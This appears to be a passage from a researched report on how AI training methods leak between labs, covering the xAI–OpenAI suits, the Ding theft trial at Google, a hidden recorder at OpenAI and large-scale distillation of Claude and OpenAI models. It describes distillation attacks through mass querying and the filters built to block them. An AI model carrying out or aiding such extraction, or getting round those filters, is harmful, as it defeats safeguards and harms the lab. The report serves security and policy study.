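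xAI gave notice of an appeal on 13 July. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. The Act allows this when a plaintiff sues in bad faith, but Beck Reed Riden notes that such awards are rare. Most courts require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive, so winning two dismissals doesn't entitle OpenAI to the money.

Apple sued OpenAI in the same month, also over former employees and confidential information. That dispute concerns OpenAI's consumer hardware business, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*, and offers little evidence about how training methods spread.

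### What the suits reveal about the spread of methods

The evidence that files moved is fairly strong, at least in Li's case, where xAI says it has logs and a written admission. But xAI traced the files only as far as his personal accounts. None of the rulings found that OpenAI received any of xAI's code or used any of its methods.

Of the evidence in the two suits, the presentation comes closest to showing that someone carried a method to another company in memory. Job interviews are a plausible way for this to happen. Engineers at the hiring company know which problems they are stuck on, the candidate wants to impress them, and a remark such as "we stopped doing that because it didn't scale" could save weeks of experiments. A candidate who reveals a secret still breaks a duty to the old employer. But after Lin's ruling, an employer that asks ordinary questions and has no reason to think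 the answers are confidential runs little legal risk, though the appeals court could take a different view.

Even if a stolen method reached a competitor's model, the owner would have trouble proving it. Beck Reed Riden contrasts this with older technology, where outsiders could sometimes see the evidence. In one software case, a rival's product had the same odd bugs as the original. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of taking its source code to a new competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another accused employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. The judge ordered a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant before trial.

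Language models offer fewer such clues. A model trained with someone else's method has its own weights and doesn't contain the original program, so it wouldn't reproduce the program's bugs in any obvious way. Speed is also weak evidence of theft. DeepSeek had a working reasoning model online 69 days after OpenAI announced o1, and its published experiments give a good explanation without theft. If the rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks is true, even a very fast copy can be innocent. A plaintiff would probably need the rival's internal records, but has to present a plausible case before a court will order the rival to hand them over.

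Companies sue when they find copied files, but a researcher who remembers a rule about choosing training problems leaves no log entry. The lack of proven transfers is therefore poor evidence that researchers take few methods with them when they change labs. The suits also can't be used to estimate how common copying is, because they include only the cases that a company detected and chose to pursue.

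### Lawsuits and the useful life of a method

xAI's suit against OpenAI took 264 days from filing to final dismissal, and never reached the stage at which OpenAI would have had to open its internal records. That is about twice as long as DeepSeek took to release R1 after OpenAI announced o1. If methods improve between threefold and tenfold a year, they would have improved by a factor of about 2.2 to 5.3 while the suit was going on. Had xAI won on that day, a ban on using its July 2025 techniques might have cost OpenAI little, because OpenAI would probably have replaced many of them already.

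Damages don't expire in the same way, and the threat of a large award may deter a company from using files it knows to be stolen. Emergency orders are also fast enough to be useful. Lin restrained Li 39 days after the alleged copying. xAI took 17 of those days to notice the upload and another 17 to negotiate with Li and prepare its suit, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a faster court. But 39 days is enough time to copy a file again or explain its contents to someone, and the order could protect the secret only if Li had done neither.

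### Is mobility good or bad?

xAI's own history is an argument for letting researchers move freely. OpenAI points out that xAI's founders included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. xAI launched its first product in November 2023 and was selling a leading model less than two years later. If those founders had been under enforceable non-competes, they might have had to wait a year or more, and the established labs would have had one fewer serious competitor. Mobility also lets useful methods reach labs that would otherwise spend money finding them again. OpenAI argues that xAI's suit was itself an attempt to frighten employees out of leaving, and a rule that presumed disclosure would have made such threats more effective.

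The opposing argument is that research is less profitable if a rival can get the results by hiring the researchers who produced them. xAI says that it has invested billions of dollars in its technology and that further advances depend greatly on protecting secrets. Without non-competes, a lab relies largely on pay and loyalty to keep its staff, and neither is certain to work. xAI says it arranged Li's second share sale, worth $2.2 million, partly to retain him, but he resigned three days after receiving the money.

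A method also becomes easier to steal once researchers have carried it to several companies. A foreign intelligence service can try to take it from whichever company has the weakest defences, and the lab that invented the method has no control over security at the others.

Both companies were arguing their own side of a lawsuit, and neither filing measures how much mobility helps competition or harms research. xAI also benefited from the freedom to change labs that it later complained about. Still, the history of o1 suggests that the harm a departure does to the leader depends heavily on timing, and is greatest when the person knows about methods that no product has yet revealed. Someone who left OpenAI for DeepSeek on the day OpenAI announced o1 could have brought R1 forward by at most 130 days. Someone who left in the summer of 2023 might have saved DeepSeek more than a year, if Q* was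 already essentially the same method.

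## Criminal cases: theft and spying at Google and OpenAI

Copying a company's files can lead to a criminal charge as well as a lawsuit. The company can sue for damages or a court order. To win a conviction, the government must prove every element of the offence beyond a reasonable doubt. Prosecutors have powers that a company lacks, such as search warrants, so a criminal case can produce better evidence of what someone took and what they meant to do with it.

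The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, began in 2024 and provides the fullest record. A second case, against a former OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room, has not yet gone to trial.

### The two offences

Federal law has two offences for stealing trade secrets. Both cover taking a secret, copying or sending it without permission, and knowingly receiving a stolen one, but they differ in what the offender must intend. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Ding uses the wording of both. The penalties below are the maximum for an individual on each count.

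| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, economically | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one, in any way |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intends it | Intends it or knows it will follow |
| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Not part of the offence |
| Maximum penalty | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

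Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments because the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure. The benefit to a foreign government could be reputational or strategic.

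But Chhabria also warned prosecutors that they would have to show an intended or known benefit to the Chinese state, not only to China as a country or to Ding himself. An engineer who steals secrets to get rich from a startup in Shanghai commits theft, but it is espionage only if he also intends the government to benefit or knows that it will.

### What Ding copied, and when

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI, run efficiently in its data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began copying confidential documents. He pasted their contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. According to the indictment, this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By 2 May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

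During the same period he was building a second career in China, which he never mentioned to Google.

| Period | Google's files | Business in China |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2022 | Ding starts uploading | The head of a Beijing startup, Rongshu, offers him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Uploads continue from time to time | He stays in China and meets investors for Rongshu |
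| May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends | He is running his own startup, Zhisuan, and applies to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for new companies |
| November 2023 | | He pitches Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus conference in Beijing and cites Chinese government policy on AI to potential investors |
| December 2023 | He uploads more files, then downloads the earlier ones to his own computer | He applies to a state-sponsored talent programme; a Zhisuan memo proposes selling to government agencies and universities |

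Published counts of the material vary. The Department of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, gives more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, figures given at a hearing in June 2026. The 2,000-page figure probably covers only the pages containing the secrets named in the charges.

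### How Google found out

Google restricted these documents to employees whose work related to them. Ding was one of them, so limiting access by job could not have kept him out. Google also logged transfers from its network to outside storage, but for a year and a half nobody there connected the log entries with a theft.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed these uploads before the earlier ones. When an investigator questioned him on 8 December, Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted every copy of Google's non-public information, but didn't mention the 1,000 files in the first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

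On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at the MiraclePlus conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

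Google discovered the main theft 587 days after the first upload, while xAI says it noticed Xuechen Li's copying after 17 days. Google's delay of just over 19 months was longer than the roughly 18 months between the summer of 2023, when OpenAI may have made the Q* discovery, and January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A thief who copied a training method and went unnoticed for that long could have had it for the whole time it was exclusive.

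### Chip and data-centre secrets

The charges divide the stolen secrets into seven categories. Three concern Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and cover the chips' internal specifications, the machines built around them, and the software that shares work among them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and their software. The other two concern a network card that moves data quickly between computers and the software that runs on it.

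None of the seven is a training method like the one behind o1. They don't cover which problems a model should train on, how to reward its answers or how to structure the network. The software that makes thousands of chips work together makes training cheaper, so it is arguably an algorithmic secret in a broad sense, but the chip specifications are hardware designs. Much of the material was also specific to Google, so a startup without TPUs could learn from the TPU software but couldn't simply run it. The GPU documents were probably more useful to a Chinese company, because GPUs are widely sold.

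Zhisuan planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. In November 2023, Ding sent its members a document that said of Google's system, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors proved that he took the files, and they presented evidence of what he planned to do with them. No working system built from the files is publicly known. At the end of the trial, his lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The prosecution didn't need to disprove this claim, because copying the files with the required intent was enough for the theft charges.

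### Conviction and partial acquittal

*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported Ding's arrest on four counts of theft. In February 2025 prosecutors increased the charges to fourteen counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

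On 29 June Chhabria refused to order a new trial but put off deciding whether the evidence of espionage was sufficient. On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft convictions stand.

The thefts that prosecutors described to the jury took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September to December 2023. A defendant must have criminal intent when he commits the act. At the June hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did that autumn.

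Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned to work with the government from the beginning, but Judge Chhabria saw too little evidence of that. They also argued that Ding was already seeking state customers by December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Chhabria objected that they had never told the jury that this download was itself a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

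In the August ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria also found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government connections, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

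The acquittal resulted partly from how prosecutors presented the case. If they had properly put a December theft before the jury, the espionage convictions might have survived. But even by the government's account, Ding started stealing before he made any approach to the state, and he did it as an entrepreneur looking for an advantage. This is quite different from the spying people often imagine when they hear that Chinese companies have stolen American AI secrets.

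### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was also ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction.

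The State Department then imposed sanctions on his business network on 19 October. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists five targets: the investment company MiraclePlus, two funds it manages, a partnership that one of those funds owns, and Zhisuan, which MiraclePlus had agreed to fund in return for 7% of the company. Americans may not invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Losing access to American money could matter more to a venture investor like MiraclePlus than a fine.

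The sanctions are consistent with the acquittal because they rest on a different law. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the president signed in January 2023, the government must sanction foreign persons that it identifies as having knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft has to pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that the Act also covers those who gave such a theft significant financial or material support. Sanctions require neither a jury verdict nor proof of intent to help a foreign government. They are also weak evidence that MiraclePlus or anyone else gained technology from Google's files, because an investor can be sanctioned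 for having funded the company that took them.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

The second case concerns speech, which file-transfer logs don't record. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

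Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and the evidence so far consists of unproven allegations by prosecutors and his former employer. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that security cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there. Those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and technical progress.

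Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reported further allegations that a second device turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October and that Alfozan had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and another relative, leaving three days after his arrest. Prosecutors also alleged in October that he was often in touch with a Saudi royal over WhatsApp, according to Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026). If true, these allegations might interest a jury, but each could have an innocent explanation. People fly home one way for many reasons, and contact with a royal is not evidence of an order from the Saudi government.

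Prosecutors charged him with one count of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept private conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They have not charged him with espionage, and as of mid-October they had not alleged a motive or said that any foreign government directed him. To convict him, they don't need to show that the recorder captured a trade secret or that anyone else heard the recording. A guilty verdict would therefore not establish whether OpenAI lost a method.

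The recorder's contents were encrypted when OpenAI found it, and the published material doesn't show what it captured. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data, but a recorder would pick up conversation. Executives meeting for two days would probably not discuss the settings for a training run, though they could easily mention that a new approach had worked. Rivals didn't know this about reasoning models before September 2024. For this reason, RAND's specialists had added listening from inside a building to their list of ways to steal a method.

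Alfozan has been in custody without bail since his arrest. Constantin reported that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027, after the defence asked for a speedy trial. Chhabria, who is again the judge, expressed concern at a hearing in November that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Prosecutors had until 24 November to hand over FBI reports.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

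An earlier theft at OpenAI led to no known prosecution. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its AI technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the hack in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

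This incident is closer to a theft of algorithmic secrets than Ding's case, because staff were discussing how the technology worked. But it is much less well documented. No indictment lists what the hacker took, and outsiders can't tell whether the messages contained usable methods or only fragments of conversation. No court has publicly tested the company's view that no government was involved.

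There is similarly little official evidence of state operations targeting labs' methods. Neither the Ding trial nor the charge against Alfozan has established that one took place. The broadest official accusation concerns distillation, which needn't reveal any training method. The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

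### What a count of prosecutions leaves out

A theft appears in the court record only if the owner notices it, identifies a suspect and tells the authorities, and they decide they can prove a crime. The 2023 intrusion isn't in the record because OpenAI kept it private, and the public knows of it only because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Ding's main theft nearly went unnoticed, since Google might not have searched his old network history if he hadn't pitched his company on a stage in Beijing.

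The number of proven thefts is therefore a lower bound on the number that occurred. It includes only convictions, because some charges are mistaken, and even a conviction can be overturned on appeal, as Ding's still might be. His case doesn't raise the lower bound for thefts of training methods, because he took other kinds of secret. Estimating how many thefts went undetected requires assumptions about how often labs detect theft, which can't be drawn from the court record alone.

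A rise in prosecutions does not necessarily mean that theft is rising. Federal officials now describe protecting AI secrets as a counterintelligence priority, and labs have become more watchful. Both changes would bring more cases to court even if the number of thefts stayed the same.

Careless thieves are also more likely to be caught. Someone who uploads a thousand files, asks a colleague to scan his badge and then advertises his startup leaves a lot of evidence, while an employee who memorises one good idea leaves almost none. A competent intelligence service would try to leave as little as possible. If careful thieves are better able to use what they take, the cases that reach court understate the average benefit of stealing.

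Prosecution itself makes it harder to tell how much stolen secrets help. The FBI took Ding's devices about seven months after he applied to MiraclePlus, so nobody will learn what Zhisuan might have built in two years with Google's documents. It might have built nothing, since Ding would still have needed engineers, thousands of chips and the unwritten knowledge of the Google teams that designed the system, and the judge had a low opinion of his organisation. But a startup stopped so early doesn't show how much the same files would have helped an established Chinese lab that already had the chips and staff.

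## Copying a model through its outputs

A company can copy much of what a rival's model does by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers, without access to the rival's files or staff. This is called distillation, and by 2026 American labs and security agencies were complaining about it more loudly than about stolen documents.

### How distillation works

Developers call the model that answers the questions the teacher and the model that learns from them the student.

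1. The developer collects questions in areas where the student is weak, such as competition maths or software bugs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the working as the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers. Where the right answer is known, a program can do this.
4. It trains the student on the rest. At each point in a saved answer the student predicts the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's token more likely.

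If the student gives the teacher's token probability q, its error on that token is −ln q. A probability of 10% gives an error of 2.3, and raising it to 50% cuts the error to 0.7. Pretraining uses the same calculation on ordinary text.

Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant only training a student model on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The error is then −Σ p(w) ln q(w), where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and q(w) is the student's. Suppose the teacher would continue with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "but" 10%. A student trained on the probabilities learns all three from one example. Rivals mostly have to work from text, which gives the student only one word, probably "so", and the student needs many samples to learn that "but" was possible. The error measured on sampled text is the same on average, so the student can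 learn the same probabilities from text, but less efficiently.

The student learns the teacher's behaviour, including how it lays out a solution, when it checks its work and when it gives up on an approach. The teacher's outputs don't show how it was trained to behave that way. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from rewards for correct answers, but those rewards aren't part of the data when a student is trained on R1's solutions. The student's developer also doesn't get the tested problems or the software that runs and scores thousands of attempts, and doesn't learn what DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

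### A match for o1-preview in 71 days

The clearest early demonstration came from a group based at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) describes the group's work from OpenAI's announcement of o1 to 22 November 2024. The group first tried to reproduce o1 with tree search, as DeepSeek also did, and then turned to distillation.

The researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a model already good at maths, and a set of Olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. They trained the model first on long, step-by-step versions of existing solutions, to teach it the format, and then on tens of thousands of solutions derived from o1. They used no reinforcement learning.

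| Model | AIME 2024, out of 30 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 | 85.5% |
| The distilled model | 13 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model | 21 | 90.0% |

The distilled model solved one more problem out of 30 than o1-preview, which is not a meaningful lead, and it was far behind o1-mini. Still, a university group had matched a product that OpenAI had announced ten weeks earlier, without finding out how OpenAI trained it.

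A second experiment suggests that a student can learn a way of working from maths solutions and apply it elsewhere without gaining factual knowledge. The group trained a general-purpose Qwen model on about 5,000 of the solutions and their Chinese translations. Its score on one test of general answers rose from 77.2 to 87.2, and it agreed with users' mistakes slightly less often. Its score on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, went from 10.6% to 10.4%. On one of three safety tests, the score fell from 92% to 86.5%, while scores on the other two barely changed.

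### How much a copier saves

In a larger experiment, DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares the results by model size. The table lists R1 at 37 billion parameters, which counts only those it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
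| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on graduate-level science. For a model of moderate size, though, copying worked better than learning from scratch. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation, compared with 47% when DeepSeek applied its R1-Zero method directly.

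Epoch AI estimates that, overall, distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though it calls this estimate weakly supported. The reduction varies widely by test. Matching the distilled models by pretraining alone would take orders of magnitude more compute on MATH, but only several times more on GPQA. Across a broader range of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat its best open competitors of the same size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation in that case.

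If "several-fold" means fourfold, and methods improve three- to tenfold a year, distillation is worth between 7 and 15 months of progress in methods. That is a lot for a lab with little compute. Epoch AI doubts that it would cover a tenfold gap in compute. Besides the copier's continuing need for large-scale reinforcement learning, it gives three reasons for caution:

- Abilities are harder to pass on as the student gets smaller.
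- Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse in general use.
- The leading labs can keep their best models to themselves or to chosen customers.

The amount of text involved is modest. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens. At o1's output price, that much text would have cost $240,000, not much less than DeepSeek spent on the final training of R1-Zero and R1. A copier would still have avoided the earlier experiments, including the failed ones.

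Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab with no training pipeline for some ability can gain enormously from a little data from the leader's model. But in his account most distillation is more mundane, and developers pay to use a strong model to clean up and refine data they already have.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

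Within days of R1's release in January 2025, the press reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers responded during peer review of their *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They again acknowledged that the base model's training data included AI-written text from the web.

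Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' replications had shown that the recipe was good enough without them. ByteDance's DAPO run, for example, used no reasoning examples from OpenAI in its reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero could plausibly have improved in the same way. Tunstall's point carries more weight than DeepSeek's assurance, since DeepSeek hasn't published the training data.

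The denial covers only reasoning examples in R1, not other kinds of data or later models. OpenAI later made a broader accusation, telling the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had been systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching Anthropic's terms by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic said all three wanted to copy Claude's strengths in coding, tool use and long tasks. It did not object to distillation itself, which labs routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

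In September the company published new figures, naming seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows each September total divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Average per day, September report |
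|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | |

The February accusations differ greatly in scale. Assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure from Lambert, Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, or 25 times the text DeepSeek used to distill R1. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the R1 distillation text. A small number of exchanges can still be useful. Some of DeepSeek's had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in DeepSeek's own reinforcement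 learning.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through account and network records, which outsiders can't inspect. Its strongest case is against MiniMax, because Anthropic was watching that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which is hard to explain as ordinary use. The records show how many requests were made, but nobody outside these companies knows how many of the answers went into training or how much they helped.

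### Replies from governments and companies

None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. Most replies since then have come from the Chinese government.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made the accusation in April. The State Department also cabled its diplomats, asking them to raise the matter with foreign governments. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the charge and said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property.

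The argument intensified in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model it described as world-class. According to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He didn't publish the information. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

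China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, comments on the ministry's use of both arguments together. The two claims don't strictly conflict, but a government that is sure its companies are innocent has less reason to argue that the practice is common.

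On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). It described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The next day the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted on them, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

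The ministry's charge of a double standard has some merit. American labs trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The labs' best reply is that distillation can make dangerous capabilities available with fewer protections. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) objects that companies have released distilled models with much weaker safeguards than the originals, even though these models could help someone do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity.

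### Why labs hide the reasoning

A student model learns more from a full solution than from a bare answer, so the teacher's chain of thought is the most valuable part of its output. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought from the start. In an Anthropic test reported by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning still solved 71.8%, which suggests that hiding the full reasoning hinders copying but does not prevent it.

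Anthropic now encrypts Claude's reasoning when it passes through a customer's software, and uses automatic filters to block attempts to extract it. In October it said that these and other measures had reduced distillers' data collection by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as a fall of "10 to 100 times" in extracted reasoning tokens. The company calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers also pay for what they use, so a lab that is short of money would be tempted to ignore distillation. Anthropic says that refusing distillers has cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

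Hiding a model's reasoning also harms ordinary customers. A developer whose program produces a wrong result can't read the reasoning to find the mistake, or tell whether the model spent a long, expensive delay doing useful work or repeating the same thought. A summary helps only if it accurately reflects the reasoning.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction on the company's newest models. Developers can no longer change the earlier messages, instructions or tools in a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed. Many did this for good reasons, most often to shorten a long conversation. Their programs now return an error unless the developers adopt Anthropic's replacement tools or drop the affected reasoning, and dropping it can make the model use many more tokens. The filters also block a few innocent requests, fewer than one in a thousand.

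When a lab hides a model's reasoning, researchers also can't build open datasets from it, as they did from R1's, and they depend on the lab to notice when the reasoning shows signs of misbehaviour.

Labs can't hide the answers themselves, because customers pay for them. In Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, calls distillation "an unavoidable problem".

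### A matching score is not a rediscovered method

A group can match o1-preview on AIME without rediscovering OpenAI's secret. The first outside models to match it were DeepSeek's R1-Lite, which appeared 69 days after o1-preview's release, and the Shanghai group's model, which was finished after 71 days. DeepSeek soon published a training method, while the Shanghai group had a collection of o1's answers. If OpenAI had withdrawn o1 that week, DeepSeek could have kept improving its model, but the Shanghai group would have had to go back to tree search.

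Huang and colleagues recognized the problem with their own result, warning that many institutions might be distilling without admitting it, which would distort the picture of the field's progress, and that a student model's ability is limited by its teacher's. Anthropic similarly complains that people mistake progress based on American models for proof that Chinese labs can innovate around export controls on chips. Anthropic supports those controls, so the argument serves its interests, but the logic is sound. Anyone who counts a distilled match as a rediscovery will underestimate how long secrets last.

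The two are difficult to tell apart from outside. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Analysts have tried comparing the words that different models overuse, and one such comparison suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much to trust it. Models also pick up one another's phrases from the web, and some people have suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

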